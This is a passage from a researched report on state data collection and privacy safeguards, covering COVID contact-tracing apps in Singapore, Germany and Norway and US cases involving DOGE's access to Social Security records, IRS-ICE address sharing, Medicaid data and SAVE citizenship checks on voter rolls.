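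The government admitted its error and brought in a law in February 2021. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that police could use the data only for seven categories of serious offense, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape and causing death. Officials who misused it faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The government also had to stop collecting the data after the pandemic and delete what it had. The limits covered SafeEntry, the national system for checking in at buildings, and BluePass, which CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* describes as a tracing device for migrant workers.

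Because of public pressure, the new law gave the police less access than they had in January. But the government passed it under an urgent procedure that allows a bill to go through all its readings in one sitting, and a later government could extend the list of offenses just as quickly.

Singapore promised not to use data that the state could obtain. The promise failed because the minister had overlooked an existing statute, not because anyone hacked the system, broke the law or overthrew the government. DP-3T protects data differently, because the state never holds it.

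### The Luca app in Germany

Germany ended up with both kinds of system. According to *On the ethics of corona apps*, a draft law of March 2020 would have let health authorities trace people through their phones' location data. The government dropped this proposal after heavy criticism. It then planned a central Bluetooth app, but abandoned it after digital rights groups objected in an open letter. The national app it eventually released matched contacts on users' phones.

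Many restaurants and bars also used Luca, a privately developed app that replaced paper guest lists. Guests entered their contact details once and scanned a code at each venue. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the data stayed encrypted unless both the venue and the local health office agreed to unlock it.

In November 2021 a man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz, and investigators sought witnesses. According to *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), by the state's data protection authority, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, the investigators asked the health office for the restaurant's guest data, the health office got it from the operator of the Luca app, and the police contacted 21 people. 9to5Mac (2022) reported that the authorities had apparently faked an infection at the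 restaurant to obtain the data.

The Infection Protection Act expressly barred this use of the data. The state's data protection commissioner said the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it. The prosecutors conceded they had no legal basis for it, according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022).

Luca's two-key encryption had the same weakness as the Estonian servers, since it protected guests only if the key holders refused to cooperate. Luca's developers said they often received police requests and routinely turned them down, and DW knew of no other case in which police had succeeded. The harm to the 21 guests was small, but some politicians responded by urging people to delete the app, which could have weakened contact tracing during a wave.

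### What police could get from a decentralized app

The Mainz police could not have obtained a guest list from the operator of the national app, because a DP-3T server holds the keys of people who have reported an infection, without names, places or contacts. The server could record the internet address from which a phone uploaded its key, so Troncoso and colleagues recommend that it not do so.

Police could still gather evidence by seizing phones. *Privacy versus Public Health* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021) cites an example from the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay. If a Bluetooth sensor recorded a code during a burglary, police would have two weeks to check suspects' phones for signs that one had broadcast it. This could work with five suspects but would be a very slow way to identify 10,000 demonstrators.

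A government could also order developers to change the app so that it secretly uploaded everything. DP-3T's designers assume that this won't happen because outsiders would notice. That assumption is reasonable in Switzerland but weaker in a country where people can't safely report what they notice.

### Norway deletes its first app's data

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, collected far more data than TraceTogether. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), an article in the Oslo Law Review, the app combined Bluetooth with GPS and uploaded every user's movements and contacts to a central store every 20 minutes. The store kept location data for 30 days, although only the last 14 mattered for tracing. Norway tested the warnings in three municipalities but also collected data from users in the other 353. Users who wanted warnings also had to let the government analyze their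 movements.

Norway's app launched on April 16, 2020. In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority announced that it intended to temporarily ban the app's data processing. It considered the intrusion out of proportion to the benefit, because only about 14% of people aged 16 and over used the app and infections were rare (EDPB, *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*, 2020). The Norwegian Institute of Public Health disagreed but stopped collecting data and said it would delete what it had. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, warned that Norway would be less able to prevent new outbreaks (NIPH, 2020). The data had already shown that people began keeping less distance from one another around May 10, which helped officials judge whether their rules were working.

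Norway ended a highly intrusive central system within two months, without a court case or a change of government. This was possible because the health institute deferred to an independent regulator even though it disagreed with the regulator.

The replacement, launched in December 2020, used the Apple-Google system. The Oslo Law Review article calls it harmless but probably useless. By October 2021, 5,664 people had used it to warn others, or 2.7% of the 210,239 people with registered infections in that period. Even this app relied on a central health register to confirm that users had tested positive.

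### What the decentralized design gave up

White and van Basshuysen argue that the debate over contact-tracing apps paid too much attention to privacy and that central apps could have saved more lives. People often spread COVID-19 before they have symptoms, so warnings must go out quickly. An app could warn a user's contacts as soon as she reports a cough, without waiting for a test, but many coughs are not COVID-19. A central server could check whether her contacts later fell ill and, if none did, treat her report as a false alarm and release them from quarantine early. A decentralized server cannot do this because it has no record of her contacts.

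They also compare the privacy risks, multiplying the chance of each kind of breach by the harm it would do. Any skilled user of a decentralized app might identify an infected person, whereas a serious breach of a central app would probably require a malicious government. They cite a survey in which people worried more about the first risk.

This comparison makes sense for ordinary privacy but works less well for power concentration, where the danger is a malicious government. Even if many people each learn a neighbor's diagnosis, none of them gains control over a state. Singapore also shows that authorities can get access without malice, through an ordinary police power. White and van Basshuysen accept that a central app needs strict laws and independent courts and auditors, but a group seeking lasting control would try to weaken these safeguards first.

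Their complaint about Apple and Google is harder to answer. The companies announced they would support only decentralized apps, and an app without their help had trouble detecting contacts reliably while running in the background. Britain tried to build a central app anyway and gave up in June 2020. Two companies had in effect overruled an elected government on a public health question. Apple and Google used their position to limit what states could collect, but nothing obliged them to, and they could choose differently next time. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon raised the same problem.

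### Did either kind work?

The best evidence of success comes from a decentralized app. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the app's warnings prevented about one million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. The plausible range for infections is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, because nobody knows exactly how people changed their behavior after a warning. An accidental experiment supports the finding. When a new version in October 2020 sent 2.9 times as many warnings per case, the estimated benefit rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

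Kendall and colleagues had only anonymous totals, because the app's design kept more detailed data from epidemiologists as well as from the police. They could not tell how many of the people the app warned had also heard from human tracers, and they had little information on how many stayed home.

Central apps have a weaker record. Australia's COVIDSafe stored users' names or pseudonyms, phone numbers and postcodes in a national database, according to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing*. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* (Bannister-Tyrrell, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 619 cases in New South Wales, which found that COVIDSafe identified only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed. Singapore's government said that digital tools had cut average contact-tracing time from four days to less than a day and a half, but this figure combines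 TraceTogether with SafeEntry and other tools.

These results do not show that decentralized apps work better, because the two apps were used in very different conditions. England had millions of infections and too few human tracers, while New South Wales had few infections and enough tracers to leave few contacts for COVIDSafe to find. The wider research is also limited. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* reports large benefits from digital tracing, but 24 of the 37 studies it reviewed were modeling exercises. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* (Nunns, Febrey and colleagues, 2026) looked for real-world comparisons of any kind of contact tracing and found only five good enough to prioritize for COVID-19, with mixed results. The English app does show that an app can be useful without collecting contacts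 centrally.

### Where matching on phones is possible

Contact tracing suited the decentralized design unusually well, partly because the calculation is small. Troncoso and colleagues estimate that a phone that encountered 100 others every 15 minutes for two weeks would need about 6 megabytes to store their codes. Each infected person's key and date take up 34 bytes, so every phone would download less than 1.4 megabytes on a day with 40,000 new cases.

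It matters more that the phone's owner was the one who needed the answer, and so had no reason to falsify it, and that the app could warn owners without anyone knowing their names. Tax and welfare offices rarely meet either condition. A benefits office has to know whom it is paying, and it cannot let applicants' phones decide who qualifies, because some applicants would alter the result. Fraud investigators also need records that the suspect does not control.

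Parts of the approach could still be used in other government services. In the housing example, the tax agency could give the applicant a digitally signed statement that her income is below the limit, and she could show it to the housing office. The housing office would not receive her tax return, and the tax agency would not need to learn that she had applied for support. But the tax agency would still hold her income under her name, so she would still depend on the state's promise for that record.

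## United States: the Privacy Act and the Social Security files

In the United States, that promise rests mainly on laws Congress passed in the 1970s. Federal agencies keep separate files, as Estonia's do, but no independent regulator supervises what they exchange, and the president can dismiss the officials who run most agencies. Since early 2025, the Trump administration has been combining files that Congress meant to keep apart.

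### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of social scientists led by the economist Richard Ruggles proposed a federal data center. Agencies had started keeping records on punch cards and magnetic tape, and researchers had no easy way to combine them. The center would have stored copies of files from many agencies for statistical use.

The center would have needed records that identified people, because a researcher who wants to know how schooling affects income has to match each person's school record to the same person's earnings. Supporters said nobody would use the center to look up individuals. At hearings in 1966, members of Congress asked what would stop a later government from turning the collection into dossiers, and the planners had no detailed answer. Two years later, a House committee advised against building the center until its planners could guarantee privacy, and the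 government dropped the idea.

Paul Baran, an engineer whose work on networks helped lead to the internet, warned at the 1966 hearings that separate computers could pose the same danger once someone connected them. Agencies already had a common identifier for linking their records, because a 1943 presidential order required them to use Social Security numbers whenever they set up a new system for numbering people.

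### The Privacy Act and the matching rules

Congress regulated the exchange of personal data between federal agencies in the Privacy Act of 1974. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) traces the act to the abuses of the McCarthy and Watergate years, when officials drew up enemies lists and spied on activists and federal employees, and to the fear that computers would make such abuses worse. Schwartz and Trujillo are lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

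The act covers records that an agency looks up by a person's name or number. The agency may not give such a record to anyone, even another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of twelve exceptions applies. The disputes of 2025 turned largely on exceptions like these:

| Exception | What it allows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Need to know | An agency's own staff may see a record they need for their duties | The agency's leaders |
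| Routine use | The agency may disclose a record for a purpose compatible with the reason it collected it | The agency, after publishing a notice |
| Law enforcement | Another agency may obtain specific records for an authorized investigation | The heads of the two agencies, without a judge |

The act also restricts records of how people use their First Amendment rights, for example by attending a protest. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents, which excludes most of the people immigration officers look for. An early Senate bill would have created an independent privacy board, but the final act left supervision to the White House budget office.

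The routine use exception soon proved broad. In 1977 the federal welfare department compared lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll to find employees who were drawing benefits they were not entitled to. Agencies defended such comparisons as routine uses and carried out more of them.

A 1988 amendment set rules for this "computer matching". Before two agencies match their files, they must sign an agreement that states the purpose, the legal authority, the expected savings and the date for destroying the data. A data integrity board at each agency must approve the agreement, and Congress and the public must receive notice. If a match suggests that someone is cheating, the agency must verify the information independently and let the person reply before cutting off a benefit, two steps that Telangana's welfare office did not take for Bismillah Bee.

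The 1988 rules apply mainly to benefits and the federal payroll, and they exempt many law enforcement matches. The data integrity boards consist of officials from the agencies that want the match.

### The order against "information silos"

On March 20, 2025, Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, and to share and consolidate records within and between agencies, as far as the law allowed. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money, including data held by contractors. Agencies had 30 days to remove internal rules that hindered data sharing.

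The administration argued that separate files hide duplicate payments and fraud. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. In one trial, the Treasury checked payments against the Social Security Administration's full list of deaths and said it had prevented or recovered $31 million in five months.

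That trial is good evidence for data sharing, but it needed only one list, used for one purpose. An official can find out whether a payee is dead without seeing anyone's medical history. The trial supports narrow matches of the kind the 1988 rules were written to control much better than it supports open access for officials the president selects.

### DOGE at the Social Security Administration

Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) already had such access when he signed the order. He had created DOGE on his first day in office, with Elon Musk leading it in practice, and had told agencies to give it "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and systems.

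The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds bank account numbers, earnings, citizenship and medical histories for nearly everyone in the country. Under its rules, employees who had completed training and a background check could see only the data their jobs required, with names removed where possible. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a ruling by the federal Fourth Circuit appeals court, describes a standoff when DOGE asked for broader access. Career officials resigned, and a new acting head, Leland Dudek, gave DOGE the access it had requested.

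The Privacy Act's barrier between agencies offered little protection here because DOGE's team joined the SSA's staff, five as temporary employees and six on loan from other agencies. They were formally part of the SSA, so the government could rely on the need-to-know exception.

Two unions and a retirees' group sued. On March 20, the same day as Trump's order, District Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander temporarily barred the DOGE team from accessing personal records, and in April she replaced the temporary ban with a preliminary injunction. The team's members had to delete the personal data they held and remove any software they had installed. Once trained and vetted, they could use anonymized data, and they could see specific records that were not anonymized if they showed a need. The dissenting appeals judges said the government's evidence suggested at most that working this way would take longer.

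On June 6, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended the injunction while the appeals continued. In a short order, the Court listed the legal factors and concluded that the DOGE team could have the records "in order for those members to do their work", but it did not explain why the factors favored the government. The three liberal justices disagreed. Hollander's limits had kept DOGE out of the records for about ten weeks, apart from lapses the government later admitted.

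The search probably did not need such broad access. The SSA's inspector general had found that less than 1% of benefits paid from 2015 to 2022 were improper, and many of those payments were mistakes rather than fraud. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) draws on 15 hours of interviews with Dudek and conversations with dozens of other insiders. Officials said the team wanted to prove the fraud that Musk and Trump had claimed but did not seem to know how to look for it.

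### Allegations and admissions

In August 2025 Charles Borges, the SSA's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that after the Supreme Court's order, DOGE members had approved their own plan to copy the Numident, the file of everyone who has ever received a Social Security number, to a cloud server outside the agency's oversight. The file covers more than 450 million numbers, with names, birth details and parents' names. Borges did not report a theft, but without access to the server he could not have ruled one out. The agency denied his allegations, according to a press report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Larson, *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026).

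On January 16, 2026, the government filed a notice correcting several statements it had made to Hollander's court. The unions' lawyer in *AFSCME v. SSA* forwarded the notice to the Fourth Circuit (Swift, 2026). In it, the government did not confirm Borges's account but admitted a different set of events, all from before or during the injunction.

| Event | Status | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
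| On March 3, 2025, a DOGE member copied a senior DOGE adviser on an email with a file that probably held about 1,000 people's names and addresses | Admitted | Whether the adviser had the password; the SSA itself cannot open the file |
| From March 7 to 17, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside server | Admitted | What they shared, and whether it is still there |
| On March 24, a member searched personal records, four days after the court barred access | Admitted | The notice gives no reason for the searches |
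| In March, a member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group | Admitted | Whether the group received any data; the SSA had found no evidence that it did |
| DOGE copied the Numident to a server beyond the agency's oversight | Alleged by Borges | Whether anyone misused the copy |
| A former DOGE engineer kept SSA databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, to share with his new employer | Alleged by a second whistleblower | Whether it happened |

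The voter agreement matters most for power concentration. The group had obtained state voter rolls and wanted to find fraud and overturn election results in certain states. Emails suggest the group may have wanted the team to match the rolls against Social Security data. The DOGE member signed as an SSA employee, but the agreement never went through the agency's procedures for exchanging data. The SSA discovered it only in November 2025, during an unrelated review. The SSA then referred two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity, to another federal office.

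The thumb drive allegation is much less certain. Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit stressed in April 2026 that nobody had yet substantiated it and that the government had not had a chance to answer. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026) reports that American Oversight, a group that uses public records laws to investigate officials, has sued the SSA for documents about the allegation.

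### The Fourth Circuit's ruling

On April 10, 2026, the Fourth Circuit canceled Hollander's injunction. But it sided with the unions, by nine votes to six, in holding that people suffer a real injury when an agency opens their records to someone with no right to see them, even if that person never misuses them. The government had argued that it made no difference which federal employees saw the data, but Judge Heytens compared DOGE to a janitor who reads a journal that a patient wrote for a psychiatrist in the same office.

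A different majority of nine voted to cancel the injunction. Heytens reasoned that an emergency order is justified only if a court could not repair the harm later, and that here a court could award money or order DOGE to destroy what it had taken. He called the January admissions alarming but considered only the evidence Hollander had in April 2025. Judge King, writing for the six dissenters, objected that the court was deciding the case on facts that everyone now knew were false. He described the DOGE members as "rogue actors" whose activities were hidden from the SSA itself.

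Neither of Heytens's later remedies looks dependable. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that the Privacy Act does not allow damages for distress, so someone who lost no money when a stranger read their medical file would probably receive nothing. An order to destroy the data works only if someone knows where all the copies are, and the SSA cannot tell whether its data is still on Cloudflare.

The case then returned to Hollander, who allowed the unions to start gathering evidence (Hollander, 2026). The government asked her to reverse this, arguing that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team (Social Security Administration, *Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court’s April 14 Order*, 2026). She refused in June (Hollander, *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Rescind or Stay*, 2026). Two Democratic senators were also still trying to find out what had happened to the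 data, and in July they called the agency's answers inadequate (Bracken, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*, 2026).

In a similar case that has gone further, a federal court in New York ruled in October 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, broke the law by disclosing millions of federal employees' records to DOGE. The court has not yet decided on a remedy (Trujillo, 2026, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*). The ruling came more than a year and a half after DOGE first gained access.

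### Listing living people as dead

The SSA can also do harm without transferring its files. In April 2025 news organizations reported that the agency had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of deaths to push them to leave the country. Banks, employers and benefits offices check the list, so a person on it can lose a job, a bank account and benefits without a hearing. Officials said the people had criminal records or links to terrorism.

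*Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a former senior SSA official alleges the administration discussed doing the same to millions of people. There is no evidence that it carried out a plan on that scale. Still, the method is similar to Russia's draft register, since many institutions already act on one list.

### Tax addresses for immigration enforcement

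Millions of immigrants without legal status pay federal income tax, partly because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) long assured them that it would keep their information confidential. After President Nixon tried to use tax files against his opponents, Congress passed a separate law in 1976, stricter than the Privacy Act. Under that law, Section 6103 of the tax code makes returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. One exception lets the IRS help with nontax criminal investigations, but the investigating agency's request must contain the taxpayer's name and address.

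In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed that the IRS would answer requests for people's addresses from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The acting head of the IRS resigned. ProPublica reported that in June the agency's acting chief lawyer refused a request for 7.3 million people's addresses because he saw legal defects in it, and that his superiors forced him out two days later.

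The IRS then processed a request covering about 1.28 million people. The agency's software accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even one that was not a real ZIP code (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). A judge later observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address (Thomson Reuters, *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*). The IRS matched 47,289 people, about 3.7% of the list, and sent ICE their addresses.

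The exchange was federated, like the housing office's income check, but the IRS answered the requests in bulk and no one read them. Reviewing each request for ten minutes would have taken IRS employees about 213,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 120 people, and any of them could have noticed that the addresses were missing.

Courts reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the arrangement. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked it in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In February 2026, a court in Massachusetts also blocked the sharing, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. The same month, the appeals court in Washington refused to block the agreement in a separate case brought by immigrant groups. The central point of that opinion, written by Edwards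 (2026), is that the tax code allows the IRS to disclose an address once it has "a complete request from the proper party", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*.

In September 2026 another panel of the same appeals court upheld the November order. This was compatible with the February decision, which dealt with the agreement as written, because the September case was about how the IRS had carried it out. By then the IRS had admitted that it had answered incomplete requests. Judge Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". When the government complained that the order hindered law enforcement, she replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

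As of the September ruling, ICE cannot get addresses through the 2025 procedure, although it may still ask about a particular suspect if it meets the law's conditions. The IRS can stop sharing addresses, but it cannot take back the 47,289 that ICE already has.

### Medicaid records

States run Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. They regularly send enrollment and treatment records to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which combines them in a national database.

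In June 2025 the Associated Press reported that CMS had given DHS the records of millions of Medicaid enrollees, including people in California, Illinois and Washington State. CMS officials had objected that this was illegal, but political appointees overruled them and gave them 54 minutes to send the data. The next month CMS agreed to give ICE access to personal data on all of the roughly 79 million Medicaid enrollees.

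Democratic-led states sued, and in August a federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, barred ICE from using their residents' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. He found that the agencies had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly considering the consequences, such as sick people avoiding hospitals. The agencies then wrote a justification. In late December Chhabria ruled that immigration law clearly allows them to share basic details, such as names, addresses and immigration status, and let that sharing resume in January 2026. He kept the block on medical information and on data about citizens and permanent residents.

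The injunction delayed ICE's use of Medicaid addresses by nearly five months and narrowed what ICE could receive. It could do little more, because Congress had never protected those addresses the way it protected tax returns.

### Palantir, AI and the "master database"

Since 2014, ICE has used software from Palantir, which also supplies Hesse's police. In April 2025 the agency gave Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and following each case until the person leaves. In May, The New York Times reported that several other agencies had adopted Foundry, a Palantir product that organizes data from many sources, and that Palantir was talking to the SSA and the IRS about using it.

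Palantir replied that it was not building a master database. It says it provides software, each customer controls its own data, and the software's access controls and logs make misuse easier to detect. Even if all of this is true, the main risk remains, because agencies that organize their files in the same product can connect them with less work whenever the officials in charge decide to. Palantir leaves that decision to its customers, unlike Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

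There is some evidence that AI is being used on the joined data. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described a Palantir tool called ELITE, which shows ICE officers possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely they are to live at a given address. Its sources include the health department that runs Medicaid. ICE also uses large language models, through Palantir, to summarize and translate tips from the public. The address scores could cause many serious mistakes. If 5% of the addresses from the IRS were out of date, officers would visit about 2,400 wrong homes.

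No public evidence shows that anyone has run a language model across tax, health and Social Security files to profile the whole population, or that a single database holds every agency's records on every American. The administration denies having built such a database, but its position is harder to defend for smaller collections. In June 2026, a federal judge found in a case about voter checks that several agencies had created "a centralized federal database" of citizens' private information (Sooknanan, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion*).

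### Which safeguards worked

Only injunctions stopped any transfers in these cases. The Medicaid injunction blocked the sharing of medical information and of data about citizens and permanent residents, but eventually allowed addresses to be shared. The tax injunction ended the 2025 procedure for sharing addresses, though only after ICE had received the first batch. The wording of the tax law helped the judges, because Section 6103 lists what a request must contain and they could compare ICE's requests with that list. Under the Privacy Act, Hollander had to decide how much data DOGE needed. Officials who willfully break the tax law also face personal penalties. The appeals court reminded them of this and said the IRS was "on notice twice over", according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. But the president can pardon federal crimes, so the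 threat of prosecution is weakest when he wants the data himself.

American officials refused improper requests more often than Dutch municipal clerks did in 1941, and faced some personal consequences for it. Their refusals delayed the transfers by an hour to a few weeks. Refusing provides lasting protection only if the officials who refuse keep their jobs.

Whistleblowing did not stop any of this, but it showed Congress and the public where to look. Borges resigned within days of his complaint. The January admissions came from a review the SSA carried out for audit and litigation purposes. The lawsuit still mattered after the unions lost their injunction, because government lawyers had to correct statements they had made to the court that turned out to be false.

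Inspections took even longer. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, in his first week in office. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) answers to Congress, so Trump could not stop its work in the same way. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) appeared at the end of September, almost three months after DOGE's central organization closed.

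The safeguards that failed most completely depended on one part of the executive branch refusing another. The president can at any time dismiss the treasury and homeland security secretaries, who signed the tax agreement; the health secretary, whose department released the Medicaid files; and the head of the budget office that supervises the Privacy Act. The Estonian bank LHV could refuse the state's requests for customers' statements because it did not answer to the government.

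The American states are in a similar position to LHV, since no president can dismiss a governor. The states could take the Medicaid dispute to court, but they could not withhold the records, because they had already sent copies to the federal government.

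## United States: citizenship checks on voters through SAVE

States still control their lists of registered voters, which the federal government wants. The United States has no national register of citizens like Denmark's, but since May 2025 state officials have been able to check the citizenship of almost everyone on a voter roll with a federated search, which serves much of the same purpose. The search runs through the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE), operated by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles green cards and naturalization.

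### From benefits checks to voter rolls

Congress created SAVE in 1986 so that benefits offices could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for help. For nearly four decades it searched mainly DHS immigration files. An office had to enter a DHS-issued identifier, such as the number on a green card, and could check only one person at a time. SAVE could not confirm the citizenship of most people born in the United States, because DHS had no file on them.

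States have been able to use SAVE for voter checks since 2005. Friedman and Orey's *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (2026) explains that they rarely did so because election offices seldom had the DHS numbers and had to pay for each query. Other agencies used SAVE heavily. The government's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) reports a total of 24.7 million verifications in fiscal year 2024.

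In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give state and local election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship, and ordered the SSA to open its files for the same purpose. The two agencies signed an agreement on May 15 and launched the new SAVE a week later. It can search the Numident, the Social Security file that Charles Borges accused DOGE of copying, so a state can check the citizenship of someone born in the United States by entering a Social Security number, or now just its last four digits. Officials can also upload a whole list of voters and check them all at once.

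Before a court stopped it in June 2026, the new SAVE system was processing more than a million requests a day, according to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*. At that rate, it could check every adult in the country, about 270 million people, in nine months. Most of SAVE's requests were unrelated to voting. Federal agencies submitted more than 298 million requests while carrying out orders to keep ineligible immigrants off public benefits.

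### One voter's record

Suppose Elena received a Social Security number as a permanent resident in 2004, became a citizen in 2015 and then registered to vote in Louisiana. The state has her name, her birth date and the last four digits of her number.

An election official enters these details in a spreadsheet, along with those of thousands of other voters and the reason for the check, and uploads the file to SAVE. SAVE forwards the data to the SSA, whose software compares it with the Numident. The SSA tells DHS whether the number, name and birth date each match. It also reports a citizenship code, Elena's state or country of birth, whether she has died, and her alien registration number if the SSA has it. Because Louisiana supplied only four digits of her Social Security number, the SSA also sends DHS the full number.

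Elena's citizenship code is "B", which means a legal alien who may work. The SSA doesn't require people to report that they have become citizens. According to PolitiFact, the agency has historically relied on them to volunteer the change in person. If someone has supplied a DHS number for Elena, SAVE automatically searches 16 more federal systems, which may show that she was naturalized. If they don't, an analyst reviews the case. Without a DHS number, the automated search ends and Louisiana gets a message asking for one. The state probably doesn't have it, so it has to ask Elena for proof of citizenship.

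| | What it receives | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | A message that confirms Elena's citizenship or asks for more information, and whether she is listed as dead | Its voter roll, plus a file of results it can download for the whole list |
| DHS | Everything Louisiana uploaded and everything the SSA sent back | Records of SAVE checks, and Elena's full Social Security number |
| SSA | The details Louisiana uploaded | The Numident, as before |

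DHS learns the missing five digits of Elena's Social Security number, but Louisiana never does. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) notes that the SSA supplies them for DHS's own records. DHS also gets the missing digits for Elena's neighbor, who was born in Baton Rouge and may never have dealt with DHS. The government told the Supreme Court that blocking the new SAVE prevented DHS from updating its records with the SSA's citizenship data. DHS, the agency in the middle of this federated search, therefore builds up its own store of data from other agencies' replies.

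### What the checks found

By September 2026 the new SAVE had confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, about one in 2,270. Counts from that spring differ. *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026) gives about 10,000 flags among 49 million registrations, while The Washington Times (2026) reports more than 25,000 as of March. By then DHS had sent more than 20,000 names to its Homeland Security Investigations unit. The checks had also found more than 330,000 dead people on the rolls.

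The best study of SAVE's errors is by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, which had detailed data from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that 22% of the people SAVE flagged there turned out to be citizens. The true share could be higher, because when a citizen ignores the letter asking for proof of citizenship, the error goes undetected.

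Some counties had worse results. In Travis County, Texas, the state's public safety department had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people SAVE flagged. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 people, more than half of them citizens, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. The county clerk found that one of her employees had helped the second man on the list register to vote at his naturalization ceremony.

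NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes a Texan named Nel who had been voting for almost ten years when he got a notice questioning his citizenship. Texas demanded proof of citizenship from at least four members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group. All were naturalized citizens whose Social Security records were out of date. Two provided proof and stayed registered, while Texas canceled the registrations of two who did not.

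USCIS reported to Congress that its accuracy was 98% in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and it lowered its target to 97%. The 98% figure covers only the cases that its staff check by hand. If SAVE had wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 60 million voters it had checked by then, it would have made 1.2 million false flags, more than 40 times the total number of flags it actually made.

### Why rare noncitizens make flags unreliable

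As with concealed cars in Telangana, even an accurate check can produce mostly false flags when it searches for something rare. Let p be the share of registered voters who are noncitizens, e the share of citizens whom the check wrongly flags, and d the share of noncitizens it catches. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = e(1 − p) ÷ [e(1 − p) + dp]

If the 22% from the four jurisdictions applies to all 28,635 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens, or one voter in 10,300, and correctly flagged about 22,300 noncitizens, or one in 2,900. Noncitizens appear to be much rarer among Utah's voters. Friedman and Orey report that the state checked more than two million voter records in April 2026 and found 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones.

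The table shows the results per million voters if the check catches every noncitizen (d = 1). The error rate of one in 1,000 is invented for comparison.

| Noncitizens on the roll | Citizens wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 343 (national estimate) | 97 (national estimate) | 22% |
| 26 (Utah) | 97 (national estimate) | 79% |
| 343 (national estimate) | 1,000 (invented) | 74% |
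| 26 (Utah) | 1,000 (invented) | 97% |

SAVE could therefore be right about most of the people it flags in one state and wrong about most of them in another. It is also much less accurate for naturalized citizens, who make up roughly a tenth of eligible voters, because outdated Social Security records affect them almost exclusively. If nearly all the errors fall on them, SAVE wrongly flags about one in 1,000 naturalized voters and hardly anyone born in the country.

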